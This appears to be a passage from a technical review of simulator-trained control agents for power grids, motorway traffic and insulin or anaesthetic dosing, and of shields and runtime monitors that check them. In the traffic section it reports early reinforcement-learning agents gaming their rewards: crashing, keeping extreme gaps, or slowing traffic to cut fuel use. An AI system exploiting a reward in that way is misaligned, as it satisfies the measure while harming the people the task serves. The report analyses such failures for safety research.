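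Grid2Op's steady-state calculation doesn't represent the three failures described above. It leaves out the growing oscillations of 1996, inverter controls that could shut down during a twentieth of a second of low voltage, as in Odessa, and overvoltage relays. In the standard environments, every generator holds its voltage at a set value, including the wind and solar plants, but Spanish wind and solar plants did not do this. In Iberia, 84 seconds passed between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of the last link to France, which is less than a third of one Grid2Op step.

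In Grid2Op, demand follows a prepared series of values whatever the voltage does, but real loads can disconnect suddenly. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) mentions a fault in July 2024 after which about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected because of its own voltage protection.

These gaps matter more because agents can be rewarded for actions that raise voltage. Their usual task is to relieve overloaded lines, often by switching lines and rearranging substations, and many rewards are based on the spare capacity on each line. Reconnecting a line generally increases that reward, but it was also one of the actions that raised the voltage in Spain. Grid2Op would understate that rise if its generators held their voltages perfectly.

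A developer could train an agent in a dynamic simulator instead, but this would take a lot of computing time. In Albustami and Taha's tests on the 2,000-node grid, each simulated event covered only a few seconds of grid operation but took about 64 to 150 seconds to compute on average. At that rate, a million simulations would occupy one processor for two to five years. Their approximate test takes about three seconds per event, so it would be easier to use for checking a finished agent's actions than for training an agent from the beginning. The simulator would also need correct relay settings, which the models in Texas lacked.

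An agent that chooses an action every five minutes couldn't stop such a cascade once it had begun. Albustami and colleagues calculate how much automatic control a grid must hold in reserve to keep plants connected. In their simulations, fast electronic compensators begin to respond after 20 milliseconds and plants' own reactive-power settings after 100 milliseconds, while manually switched reactors take 30 seconds. They found that control rooms have no tool for working out how much of this fast reserve they need. An agent could help by keeping enough available, but only if its reward or limits include the reserve.

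In 2026, learned controllers for transmission grids are used mainly for research and advice. In the 2023 system described earlier, the agent proposes switching actions and a human operator chooses among them. AI4REALNET, a European research project whose partners include the French and Dutch grid operators, uses simulations to test AI assistants for control rooms. No transmission operator appears to let a learned agent switch lines without a person's approval.

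That approval is only as reliable as the tools the operator uses to check the proposal. Static contingency analysis, for example, would miss the plant relays, just as the agent did. The checks may also be too slow: EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout, and warned that rapid switching can outpace security software, which typically runs every five or ten minutes. An agent that proposes new actions within seconds could worsen this problem unless operators wait for a new check after each action.

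## Do agents trained in traffic and patient simulators behave acceptably outside them?

Researchers have tested a few simulator-trained agents on public roads and in patients. Some of these agents copy a controller that people already trusted, so a good result mainly confirms that the copy is accurate. Others found their own strategy by reinforcement learning and could therefore have exploited an error in the simulator. Most of the road evidence is about agents that found their own strategy, and most of the insulin evidence is about copies.

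### From a ring road to a motorway

The road tests grew out of an experiment by Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. Twenty-two people drove round a 260-metre circular track with instructions to keep up with the car ahead, without knowing the purpose of the experiment. Stop-and-go waves soon formed, although nothing blocked the track. The researchers then had an automatic controller drive one of the cars at a steady speed unless the gap ahead became too small. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, report that this car cut the variance in speed by 50 to 80% and fuel use by 20 to 40%.

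The ring-road controller was a hand-written rule. The track also had only one lane, so other drivers could not cut into the gap the controlled car left in front of it, as they can on any motorway.

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project's general goal was to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient. Most of the cars were Nissans running a controller that Jang and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning.

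The team had used full traffic simulators before, but these need careful calibration and run slowly with hundreds or thousands of cars. For Interstate 24, they recorded the speed of a car driving in real traffic there and had the first car in a single simulated lane reproduce it. The agent's car came next, followed by 24 cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. The recording supplied realistic waves, and the driver model simulated how the cars behind would respond if the agent drove differently from the original driver, which the recording couldn't show.

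In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) chose the model's parameters so that waves grow whenever traffic moves slower than 18 m/s (65 km/h). Experiments support this as a description of human driving. But the agent's benefit in the simulator depends on how strongly the simulated drivers amplify a wave. If real drivers amplify it less, the agent would have less to improve.

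### Mistakes the simulator caught

The first versions of the agent behaved badly in simulation because of what their rewards left out:

| Version | Reward | Behaviour in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | penalises the agent's own fuel use and hard acceleration | crashes, and leaves very large gaps |
| 2 | adds a fixed bonus per step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | still crashes, and usually worsens fuel economy |
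| 3 | counts the fuel used by the 24 cars behind as well | stops crashing, but keeps the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | adds a small penalty for large gaps | keeps reasonable gaps, and all cars together get 23% more miles per gallon |

The first version penalised every step, and a crash presumably ended the run and the penalties with it. Jang and colleagues also note that stopping uses the least energy, which is the same fault seen in the agent that parked on the motorway ramp. The team didn't need road tests to find these problems, because a simulator that represents gaps and collisions can reveal that a reward ignores them.

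A later agent, which controlled the car at lower speeds, had a similar fault. In simulated free-flowing traffic, it reduced the average speed from 72 to 52 mph, which raised fuel economy. The team therefore trained a second agent to take over above 60 mph. In the free-flow test, the combined controller kept up with the traffic and saved no fuel.

In simulations where the combined controller controlled 4% of cars, fuel economy improved by 21 to 30% on a recording with a strong stop-and-go wave, but by only 3% at a bottleneck. The range comes from two versions of the speed planner, a program on a central server that sent each car a target speed based on traffic reports.

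These simulations had a single lane, so other drivers couldn't take the space the agent left. Lichtlé and colleagues tested an earlier controller with a model of lane changes that they had fitted to data from Interstate 24. Drivers now cut in ahead of the agent, and the benefit shrank on four of the six test recordings and rose slightly on the other two. It fell from 17% to 8% on one recording, and from 20% to 15% on the one with the most stop-and-go traffic. The agent had never met a cut-in during training, so these results are some evidence that it could cope with one kind of behaviour missing from its simulator.

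### What the Interstate 24 test established

On the road, the agent chose the speed and gap settings of the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control rather than controlling the brakes or accelerator directly. The cruise control followed the car ahead with its usual safety functions. The requested speed had to be between 20 and 73 mph, and at most 5 mph above or 15 mph below the car's average speed over the previous second. The team added this second limit after drivers commented on the ride. A trained driver sat in every car.

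Jang and colleagues report several faults during the week. On Monday, when only five cars ran the learned controller, the cruise control responded late, the speed planner sent only default values, and the requested speed jumped to 59 mph when a car stood still. Noisy satellite positions made stationary cars appear to be going the wrong way, which switched the controller off. On Wednesday the server went down for about ten minutes, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. None of these faults came from the model of human driving, so a better one wouldn't have prevented them. Trying each change on five to ten cars first limited how many cars the faults affected.

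By Friday 100 cars were running the controller. Their effect was hard to measure because, as Jang and colleagues put it, there was no counterfactual. Nobody can know what traffic would have been like that morning without the controlled cars, and traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison. The only day without controlled cars was Tuesday, when the weather was bad.

The team instead used 276 roadside cameras to compare vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. Those close behind had steadier speeds and lower estimated fuel use. In slower traffic, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres.

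This pattern fits the simulations, but it has other possible explanations. The controlled cars kept to particular lanes and were most numerous at particular times, so the traffic near them may have differed anyway. They also drove more slowly to open gaps, and so did the cars behind them. The fuel figures are estimates of consumption at each moment, based on speed, acceleration, road gradient and type of vehicle, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second but more per kilometre. For example, a car burning 0.8 grams a second at 15 m/s uses 20% less fuel per second than one burning 1 gram a second at 20 m/s, but about 7% more per kilometre.

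*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' own account, gives estimated savings of 15 to 20% in traffic around the controlled cars, whereas the project's 10% goal was for the whole motorway. Controlled cars were also scarcer than in the simulations, with an expected share of 1 to 3% instead of 4%.

The clearest smoothing in the published results comes from a controller that was hand-designed rather than trained. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, ran it on one Toyota during the same week and followed a single wave through the car's lane. The variance in speed was 52% lower among vehicles up to 400 metres behind the Toyota than among those ahead of it. The wave continued in a lane with no controlled car. The benefit faded with distance, and over the full 1,400 metres behind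 the Toyota the variance was 5% higher than ahead.

The team also reports that in ordinary traffic, the controller could switch off if another driver cut in closely or the car ahead braked very hard. The driver then had to restore a safe gap by hand. The radar lost the car ahead several times, and the team had to allow for this in the software. A researcher sat in the passenger seat to monitor the system.

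The test shows that a learned policy could run in dense traffic behind a car's existing safety functions. It probably smoothed traffic nearby, but the size of any fuel saving is uncertain.

### Agents that set speed limits

A second group of agents has run on the same motorway for much longer. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 67 agents that have chosen the speed limits shown on electronic signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 since 8 March 2024. Each agent reads the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit chosen by the next agent down the road. Every 30 seconds it picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Its reward favours high limits in free traffic, low limits in congestion and gradual steps as drivers approach a queue.

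The researchers trained eight agents in TransModeler, a commercial traffic simulator, on seven miles of road with one busy junction. They assumed only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. They tested the policy on a simulated copy of the full westbound route, with several bottlenecks and different rates of compliance. Before the launch, they fed the policy live sensor data without letting it change the signs, and adjusted the software until its choices looked satisfactory.

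The agents weren't copying an existing controller, but four constraints limited what they could do:

- Limits may fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. If the next sign shows 30, the program removes 50, 60 and 70 from the agent's options.
- Limits must stay close to the actual speed of traffic. If an agent chooses 30 where cars are doing 43 mph, the sign shows 50, or less if the first rule requires it.
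- No sign may exceed the legal maximum for its stretch of road.
- A single sign may not show a higher limit than both its neighbours. A sequence of 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 30, 50.

National rules for road signs impose the first constraint. Local authorities asked for the second so that they could easily explain the limits to motorists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the second constraint rules out more exotic ways of breaking up waves. It would often also have ruled out strategies that depended on a quirk of TransModeler.

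The agents' choices reached the signs without an override up to 98% of the time. This is limited evidence that the policy can be trusted, because the system runs day and night, and choosing 70 mph on an empty road is easy. The figure also seems to leave out options that the program removed before the agent chose.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the agents with the rule-based program that previously controlled the signs. In simulation, the agents had kept traffic moving better and with less variation in speed. On the road, they were 14% more accurate at warning drivers of slow traffic ahead and responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay. Both road results measure how well the signs match the traffic, so they don't show that drivers slowed down.

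The researchers assessed safety by comparing crashes before and after the speed-limit system started. The crash rate was 26% lower afterward, and the rate of secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one, was 50% lower. They describe the data as preliminary. Changes in weather, traffic or enforcement between years could also have affected the rates, and the comparison covers the whole variable-limit system, so it doesn't isolate the learned policy's contribution. Even so, this is the longest record of a simulator-trained agent in either field, with about 35 million decisions in six months, and the system was still running when the paper appeared.

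### Insulin controllers that copy a trusted program

Automated insulin delivery has a much better record in people, but mostly with programs engineers designed by hand. Many use model predictive control. The program predicts glucose with a simple model, chooses the best sequence of doses, gives the first one, and recalculates after the next sensor reading. The method tolerates model error because measurements are frequent, so a wrong prediction affects only a few minutes of dosing before the next correction.

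In one randomised trial, *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults used such a program at home for 12 days and an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor for another 12. With the program, they spent 69% of the time in the target range, compared with 61% on the ordinary pump, and 1.6% below it, compared with 3.5%. The researchers had made the program less aggressive than their earlier version to put safety first, a choice that could easily look like a loss of performance in a simulator.

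In 2024 Boris Kovatchev and colleagues published a randomised crossover trial of a neural-net artificial pancreas. They had trained a neural network to reproduce the doses of an existing model predictive controller, and each participant used both. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports that time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with the original controller, while time below range was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which matters for a small battery-powered device.

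*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a later pilot by Pryor and colleagues, which tested a fully automatic system in six adults during a week of normal life. The network took up 11 kilobytes, about a three-hundredth the size of the program it replaced. On recorded data, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the original program's, and the two did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Without announcing meals, participants spent 67.7% of the time in the target glucose range and 1.6% below it.

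These results are encouraging for running a trusted controller on cheaper hardware, but they provide little evidence about policies found by reinforcement learning. The network's doses were safe because the original controller's were, and the researchers could check each dose against a known answer. They would have no such answer for an agent that had learned a new strategy.

Even copying has a known weakness, which is that a small error can take the copy into situations its training examples didn't include, where its errors grow. The CIRCLES researchers faced this problem when they trained a network to imitate one of their own traffic controllers. They chose that controller instead of human drivers because human driving helps cause the jams. Whenever the copy reached an unfamiliar situation in simulation, they computed what the original would have done and added that action to the training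 data. The copy saved 14.5% of energy on average in ten simulated scenarios, compared with 16.6% for the original, but the team did not use the copy in the road test.

The insulin trials also don't measure the simulator's own error. Screven and colleagues' simulated patients spent 84.9% of the time in the target glucose range, well above the 67.7% in Pryor's pilot, but the programs, patients and treatment of meals all differed. To measure that error, researchers would have to run one program on virtual and real patients under the same conditions and publish both figures.

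### Insulin strategies found by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning shows far larger improvements in simulation. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* cites a study with 30 virtual patients in which median glucose risk fell by nearly half and total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days to 6. Such results are least trustworthy for low glucose, because most machine-learning researchers train on a copy of the UVA/Padova version that produced too few low readings. An agent can learn to give too much insulin if the simulated patients rarely develop low glucose as a result.

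No published trial appears to have tested a complete insulin-delivery strategy that an agent learned in a mechanistic simulator. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, name safety and the difficulty of training as obstacles to clinical use, and propose a controller with two layers of protection. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) pairs a learned controller with a limiter based on model predictive control. A first trial of such a pair could be safer than a trial of the agent alone, but much of a good result might be due to the limiter.

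Reinforcement learning has also been tested in patients without training the agent in a mechanistic simulator. In 2023 Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported a small trial, in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, of an agent trained on a model learned from hospital records. In 2024 Adnan Jafar and colleagues tested a method that adjusted people's injections for fatty meals and exercise based on their own earlier results. Neither trial shows whether a strategy learned in a mechanistic simulator works in people, but both show that careful trials of learned dosing are possible.

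Agents trained on patient records can also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. The agent in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* learned from 5,228 patients. Its estimated reward (higher is better) was 0.0 on similar patients and −0.63 on an outside group. It still did better than the clinicians in the outside group, whose estimated reward was −1.02, but its lead shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. These estimates come from past cases, and no patient received the agent's doses.

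### Anaesthetic models and unusual patients

Anaesthetists have relied on drug models inside infusion pumps for decades. In target-controlled infusion, the anaesthetist chooses a concentration of a drug such as propofol, and the pump uses a compartment model to calculate how fast to give it. The calculation may use the patient's age, weight, height and sex, so an error in how the model uses them changes the dose.

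A well-known example comes from the model that Thomas Schnider and colleagues published in 1998, based on 24 volunteers who weighed at most 123 kg. It first estimates lean body mass, which for a man of weight $W$ in kilograms and height $H$ in centimetres is

$$L = 1.1\,W - 128\left(\frac{W}{H}\right)^2$$

It then calculates clearance, in litres per minute:

$$Cl = 1.89 + 0.0456\,(W-77) - 0.0681\,(L-59) + 0.0264\,(H-177)$$

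Once concentrations have settled, the infusion rate equals clearance times the target concentration. For a man 175 cm tall and a target of 3 mg/L, the formulas give:

| Weight | Lean body mass | Clearance | Infusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 kg | 56.5 kg | 1.7 L/min | 304 mg/h |
| 130 kg | 72.4 kg | 3.3 L/min | 602 mg/h |
| 200 kg | 52.8 kg | 7.9 L/min | 1,416 mg/h |

According to the first formula, a 200 kg man has less lean tissue than a 70 kg man. The second formula then gives him a clearance greater than the blood flow from an average heart at rest, and his dose becomes more than four times that of the lighter man. The equations fit the volunteers reasonably well and give absurd results only at weights that nobody in the study had. Some commercial pumps therefore do not accept very high weights, or they stop the calculated lean mass from falling as weight increases.

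The older Marsh model for adults calculates the dose from weight alone, so it gives the same infusion to a 30-year-old and an 85-year-old of the same weight, although older patients generally need less. Later models include age and are based on data from many more patients, but *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* calls every model in use imperfect, partly because how a patient's body handles a drug can change within a short time. It also reports a remedy in which researchers measured propofol in the blood during the first hour of anaesthesia and adjusted the model to the individual.

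Another remedy is to measure the drug's effect. The bispectral index, calculated from the brain's electrical activity, estimates the depth of anaesthesia on a scale from 0 to 100, and anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60. If the model underestimates a patient's sensitivity, the index falls too far and the controller reduces the infusion. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, tested a controller that combined a drug model with this kind of feedback but was not trained by reinforcement learning. In a randomised trial of 180 surgical patients, they found it better than leaving the adjustments to the anaesthetist.

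Brett Moore and colleagues trained an agent on simulated patients to give propofol, then tested it in healthy volunteers. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*, the agent was more accurate and stable than the conventional technique. But the comparison was with figures from earlier publications, and the researchers asked for more rigorous studies in patients. This is the closest medical counterpart to the Interstate 24 agents because the agent learned its own strategy, but it was tested on the people whom the drug models describe best.

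*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* warns that dosing advice based on studies of volunteers may not suit intensive-care patients, whose illness and other medicines can change how a drug behaves. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021), in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, responded by training an agent on the records of 1,757 intensive-care patients instead of a drug model. These records come from the right population, but they can't show what would have followed a dose that no doctor gave.

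Agents are still usually tested in simulation. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* (2025) lists three recent studies of reinforcement-learned dosing, all of which used simulated patients. In one, several agents learned to give propofol with the painkiller remifentanil while keeping blood pressure and heart rate steady. The two drugs strengthen each other's effects, so a simulator for this task must model their combined effect accurately as well as the effect of each drug alone.

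## Can a model block unsafe actions, and can a system detect that the model has failed?

In some tests on public roads, a program could overrule the agent. On Interstate 24, for example, a program removed any speed limit that broke the rules, and the agent chose from the rest. Computer scientists call such a filter a shield when they compute it from a model of how the world responds to actions. If that model is wrong, the shield may let through an action it should have blocked. Researchers have therefore also built monitors, which compare the model with what the system does.

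### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety specification, which lists what must never happen, and an abstraction of the environment. The abstraction is a simplified model that lists every way the world might respond to an action, without giving the probability of each response. A program combines the two and works backwards:

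1. It marks every state that breaks the specification as losing.
2. It also marks a state as losing if every action available there could lead to a losing state.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more losing states.
4. While the agent runs, it allows an action only if no possible response leads to a losing state.

Steps 2 and 3 make the shield act early. A car heading for a cliff has to slow down well before the edge, so the shield blocks acceleration while the car is still on safe ground.

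In the worked example, a shield must keep a 100-litre hot-water tank from overflowing or running dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and people draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with nobody drawing water would add six litres. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, but nobody needs to model it, because the agent learns to save energy by trial and error while the shield keeps the water level within its limits.

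A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. The second arrangement works with an already-trained agent. If it is used during training, the developer has to decide what reward the agent gets for a replaced action. If the agent receives the reward for the safe replacement, it never learns to avoid the unsafe action. A penalty discourages the unsafe action but doesn't guarantee that the agent will give it up. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

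The calculation covers only the responses in the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues deliberately count any other response as a win for the shield, because a shield can't be designed for an environment that doesn't follow the model. If the water pressure rises and the valve lets in 3 litres a second, the shield will still allow the valve to open when the tank holds 93 litres, and the tank may overflow.

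*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a tool that generates the model from the code of a small simulated world. The tool computes the shield once, before training, and the developer can choose how strictly it guards against dangers such as sliding off a slippery path into lava. The developer doesn't have to write or even read the model, which is convenient when the agent will only act in the simulator. If the agent will drive on a real road, someone still has to check that the model is right.

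### A car that has to be able to stop

Suppose a car is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a lorry has stopped 60 metres ahead. Once a second, the agent chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or brake at 6 m/s². From speed $v$, a car that brakes at rate $B$ needs a distance of $v^2/2B$ to stop. The shield allows an action if the car could still stop in time by braking from the next second onwards:

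| Action | Distance covered in the next second | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop from there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 21 m | 22 m/s | 40.3 m | 61.3 m |
| Hold speed | 20 m | 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 53.3 m |
| Brake | 17 m | 14 m/s | 16.3 m | 33.3 m |

When the lorry is 60 metres away, the shield blocks acceleration and the car holds its speed. A second later, at 40 metres, only braking passes the test, so the car brakes and stops with 6.7 metres to spare. Qian and Mitsch used a similar rule as a reward, whereas a shield enforces it.

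If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4.5 m/s², the shield makes the same decisions, but the car needs 44.4 metres to stop and has 40. It hits the lorry at about 23 km/h, although the shield approved every action the car took.

If the developer had built the shield for the weaker brakes, it would have made the car brake at 60 metres on both wet and dry roads. A shield designed for the worst case is safer, but it makes the car drive more slowly and cautiously on the many days when the road is dry.

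### Checking the model while the system runs

Comparing predictions with measurements can reveal weak brakes, for example when the model predicts a speed of 14 m/s after one second of braking but the car is still travelling at 15.5 m/s. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such a check from a safety proof, so that passing the check guarantees that the proof applies to what the system has just done.

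The method starts with a model of both the controller and the physics, and a computer-checked proof that the modelled system stays safe. It then checks whether one pass through the model could have turned the previous measurement into the current one. This check involves differential equations and is too slow to run while a car is moving, so a theorem prover reduces it to ordinary arithmetic in advance and proves that satisfying the shorter formula is enough to pass the original check.

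Mitsch and Platzer also use a water tank as their example. The tank can hold $m$ litres and now holds $x$. A controller chooses a net flow $f$ of at most 1 litre a second in or out, and acts again within $\varepsilon$ seconds. After $t$ seconds the level is $x_{\text{new}}$, and the monitor checks that:

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + f\,t, \qquad x \ge 0, \quad x_{\text{new}} \ge 0, \quad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon$$

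The first condition comes from the controller's rule, the second from the physics, and the rest from the limits of the model. Suppose the tank can hold 10 litres and the controller acts every second. At 9 litres, the controller sets a flow of 0.4 litres per second, so the level should reach 9.4 litres at the next step. If the sensor reads 9.7 litres instead, the second condition fails and a fallback controller takes over. A monitor that checked only for overflow would not detect the problem until the tank had overflowed.

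ModelPlex produces three monitors, which run at different moments:

- The controller monitor checks a proposed action before it takes effect, much as a shield does.
- The model monitor checks afterwards whether the measurements fit the equations.
- The prediction monitor checks whether an action would still be safe if the real system departed from the equations by up to a stated amount.

For example, suppose up to 0.2 litres a second might leak into the tank unnoticed. At 9.5 litres, the basic rule allows a flow of 0.5 litres a second, which could bring the level to 10.2. The prediction monitor would allow only 0.3.

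In the four-part specification at the start of this subject, a model monitor supplies the verdict "unknown", which a shield can't give. It does so one step at a time, and it needs some tolerance because sensors are noisy and no equation fits perfectly. Too little tolerance causes constant false alarms, and too much makes the monitor miss real faults.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies this kind of proof to a published set of safe-distance rules for self-driving cars. The paper notes that a proof does not establish that the model represents useful driving or that the car's software follows it. A monitor can check the software's behaviour, but it can't show that the rules make for good driving or cover everything a passenger or pedestrian cares about.

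### Learning inside and outside a proved model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combined these monitors with a learning agent. At each step, the program checks whether the last movement fitted the model. If it did, the agent may choose only actions that the proof covers; otherwise, it may choose any action.

The restriction is removed when the model fails because the list of safe actions came from that model. After the failure, nobody knows whether the actions on the list are safe or whether the excluded ones are dangerous. Letting the agent choose freely is acceptable in a simulator, but in a car or a hospital a developer would want something better than trial and error.

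Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another and can speed up, slow down or hold its speed relative to the car ahead. They trained agents by Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. They then started each trained agent from 12,848 positions. In some tests, the simulator occasionally pushed the cars two units closer together, which the proved model doesn't allow for. The table shows what happened after 100,000 training steps:

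| Simulated world | Agent | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% chance of a push | with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% chance of a push | without monitors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented almost all the crashes, even when the model was slightly wrong. But the agents with monitors followed the car ahead steadily from fewer than 4% of the starting positions, and from the other positions they dropped too far behind. The proved model allows this because a car that keeps falling back does not crash. The agent without monitors is also a weak baseline, as it crashed from more than 80% of the positions that a careful driver could have handled.

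In a variant of the method, the agent earns reward for returning to situations that fit the model. The number of crashing positions fell from 3 to 2 with a 5% chance of a push, from 18 to 16 with a 25% chance, and from 41 to 34 with a 50% chance. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary, and differences this small show little more than that the idea deserves further tests.

### Keeping several models in play

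A developer often knows roughly how a model might be wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses that knowledge by starting with several models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The program deletes any model that a measurement contradicts, and the agent may take only actions that are safe according to every remaining model.

In the car example, the program starts with three candidate models, with braking rates of 3, 4.5 and 6 m/s². At first the car has to drive as if it had the weakest brakes, so at 20 m/s it needs 87 metres of clear road to hold its speed for another second and then stop. If braking for one second slows it from 20 to 15.5 m/s, the program can delete the models with rates of 3 and 6 m/s². The stopping distance the car must allow from 20 m/s then falls from 67 metres to 44.

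On the wet road, the car first braked when a crash was already unavoidable, so even an instant alarm would have come too late. One second of braking at 60 metres would have revealed the problem in time, which suggests testing the brakes early. One version of Fulton and Platzer's program favours informative actions like this, provided they are safe under every remaining model.

The same approach would suit the epilepsy drug discussed earlier, where the most a patient's liver can remove might be 450 or 500 mg a day. A daily dose of 375 mg gives a steady concentration of 20 mg/L in the first case and 12 mg/L in the second. If both concentrations are acceptable, a doctor can start with that dose and then use a blood test to find out which model is more accurate.

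Fulton and Platzer tested the method on the cruise-control problem, with an unknown factor that changed at random between runs and made the car's acceleration stronger or weaker than commanded. Over 1,000 training runs, the method had no crashes, compared with 204 for their 2018 method, and earned more reward. They also tested it on a simulated journey in which a car crosses a junction and then meets a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road. In this test, the program restored the full list of models at the start of each stage.

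Fulton and Platzer describe automatic changes that turn one proved model into another, so developers don't have to write every candidate by hand. For example, a change can add noise to the equations or make a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Each change also alters the controller and the proof to match. One procedure learns simple equations from past data and then proves a controller safe for them.

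The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², the first hard braking contradicts all three models. The basic program, as published, then has no models left on its list, so every action counts as "safe according to every model on the list" and the agent can do anything. A developer should add a rule for that case, such as slowing down or calling a person.

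Some wrong models are also hard to rule out safely. Only hard braking shows how brakes behave at their limit, and a doctor would not give an overdose to learn which equation describes its effects. The program therefore keeps these models on its list, and the agent stays cautious while they remain there.

### Why a model's own uncertainty is a poor warning

Many researchers instead train several models on the same data and treat disagreement among their predictions as a measure of risk. In Wang's robot experiment, described earlier, penalising this disagreement made collisions more common.

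The robot sees its surroundings through 32 laser beams that reach five metres. At each step, a planner tries 50 possible sequences of ten moves in its model and takes the first move of the best one. The planner normally prefers sequences that end near the goal. Wang added a penalty for risk, measured it in four ways, and ran 200 trials at each setting. The table gives the percentage that ended in a collision:

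| Weight of the penalty | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

With 200 trials per setting, the rise from 26% to 34% could be partly chance. But the results make it unlikely that the uncertainty penalty helped, while the other three penalties clearly did.

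The models disagreed mostly about open spaces, where the robot had little data and nothing to hit. A moving obstacle's path is easy to predict once the robot has seen the obstacle, so the models agree about the path even as the robot approaches. Across about 50,000 situations, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was slightly negative. Avoiding uncertainty therefore pushed the robot out of open spaces and into narrow gaps.

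Wang recommends testing any warning signal against real outcomes before relying on it. One test takes pairs of situations, one that led to a collision and one that didn't, and measures how often the signal ranks the first as riskier. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Uncertainty was right 60% of the time, the learned predictor 97%, and distance to the nearest obstacle essentially always. Wang would reject any signal that scores below 65% or has a correlation below 0.3, and would repeat the test while the system is in use. If a signal gets worse, the system should switch to one it can measure more directly.

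This advice is easier to follow for a robot than for a patient or a power grid. Distance predicts a collision because a collision is, by definition, a distance that has become too small. The learned predictor needed about 50,000 examples, including real collisions from earlier runs. Nobody can collect thousands of examples of blackouts or overdoses, and simulated examples would reintroduce the simulator's errors.

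The experiment used learned models, but one of its problems also applies to hand-built ones. In the comparison of four types of model, the three models in the group shared the same hand-written equations of motion, and each added its own learned correction. Disagreement among them could expose differences between the corrections but not a mistake in the shared equations. Engineers who run one grid model with a hundred different settings face the same problem. If the model has no overvoltage relays, none of the hundred runs will show an overvoltage trip, and their close agreement would look reassuring even when the danger of such trips was greatest.

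Hand-built models have the advantage that their variables usually stand for measurable quantities, such as a speed, a water level or the concentration of a drug in the blood. A monitor can therefore measure the model's error instead of estimating it.

Even a monitor of actual errors measures how far outcomes differ from the model's predictions, not how dangerous they are. A model can correctly predict a crash with high confidence, or be badly wrong about something harmless. A system therefore needs separate measures of how well the model fits and how far the system is from its safety limit.

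### When the fallback relies on the same assumption

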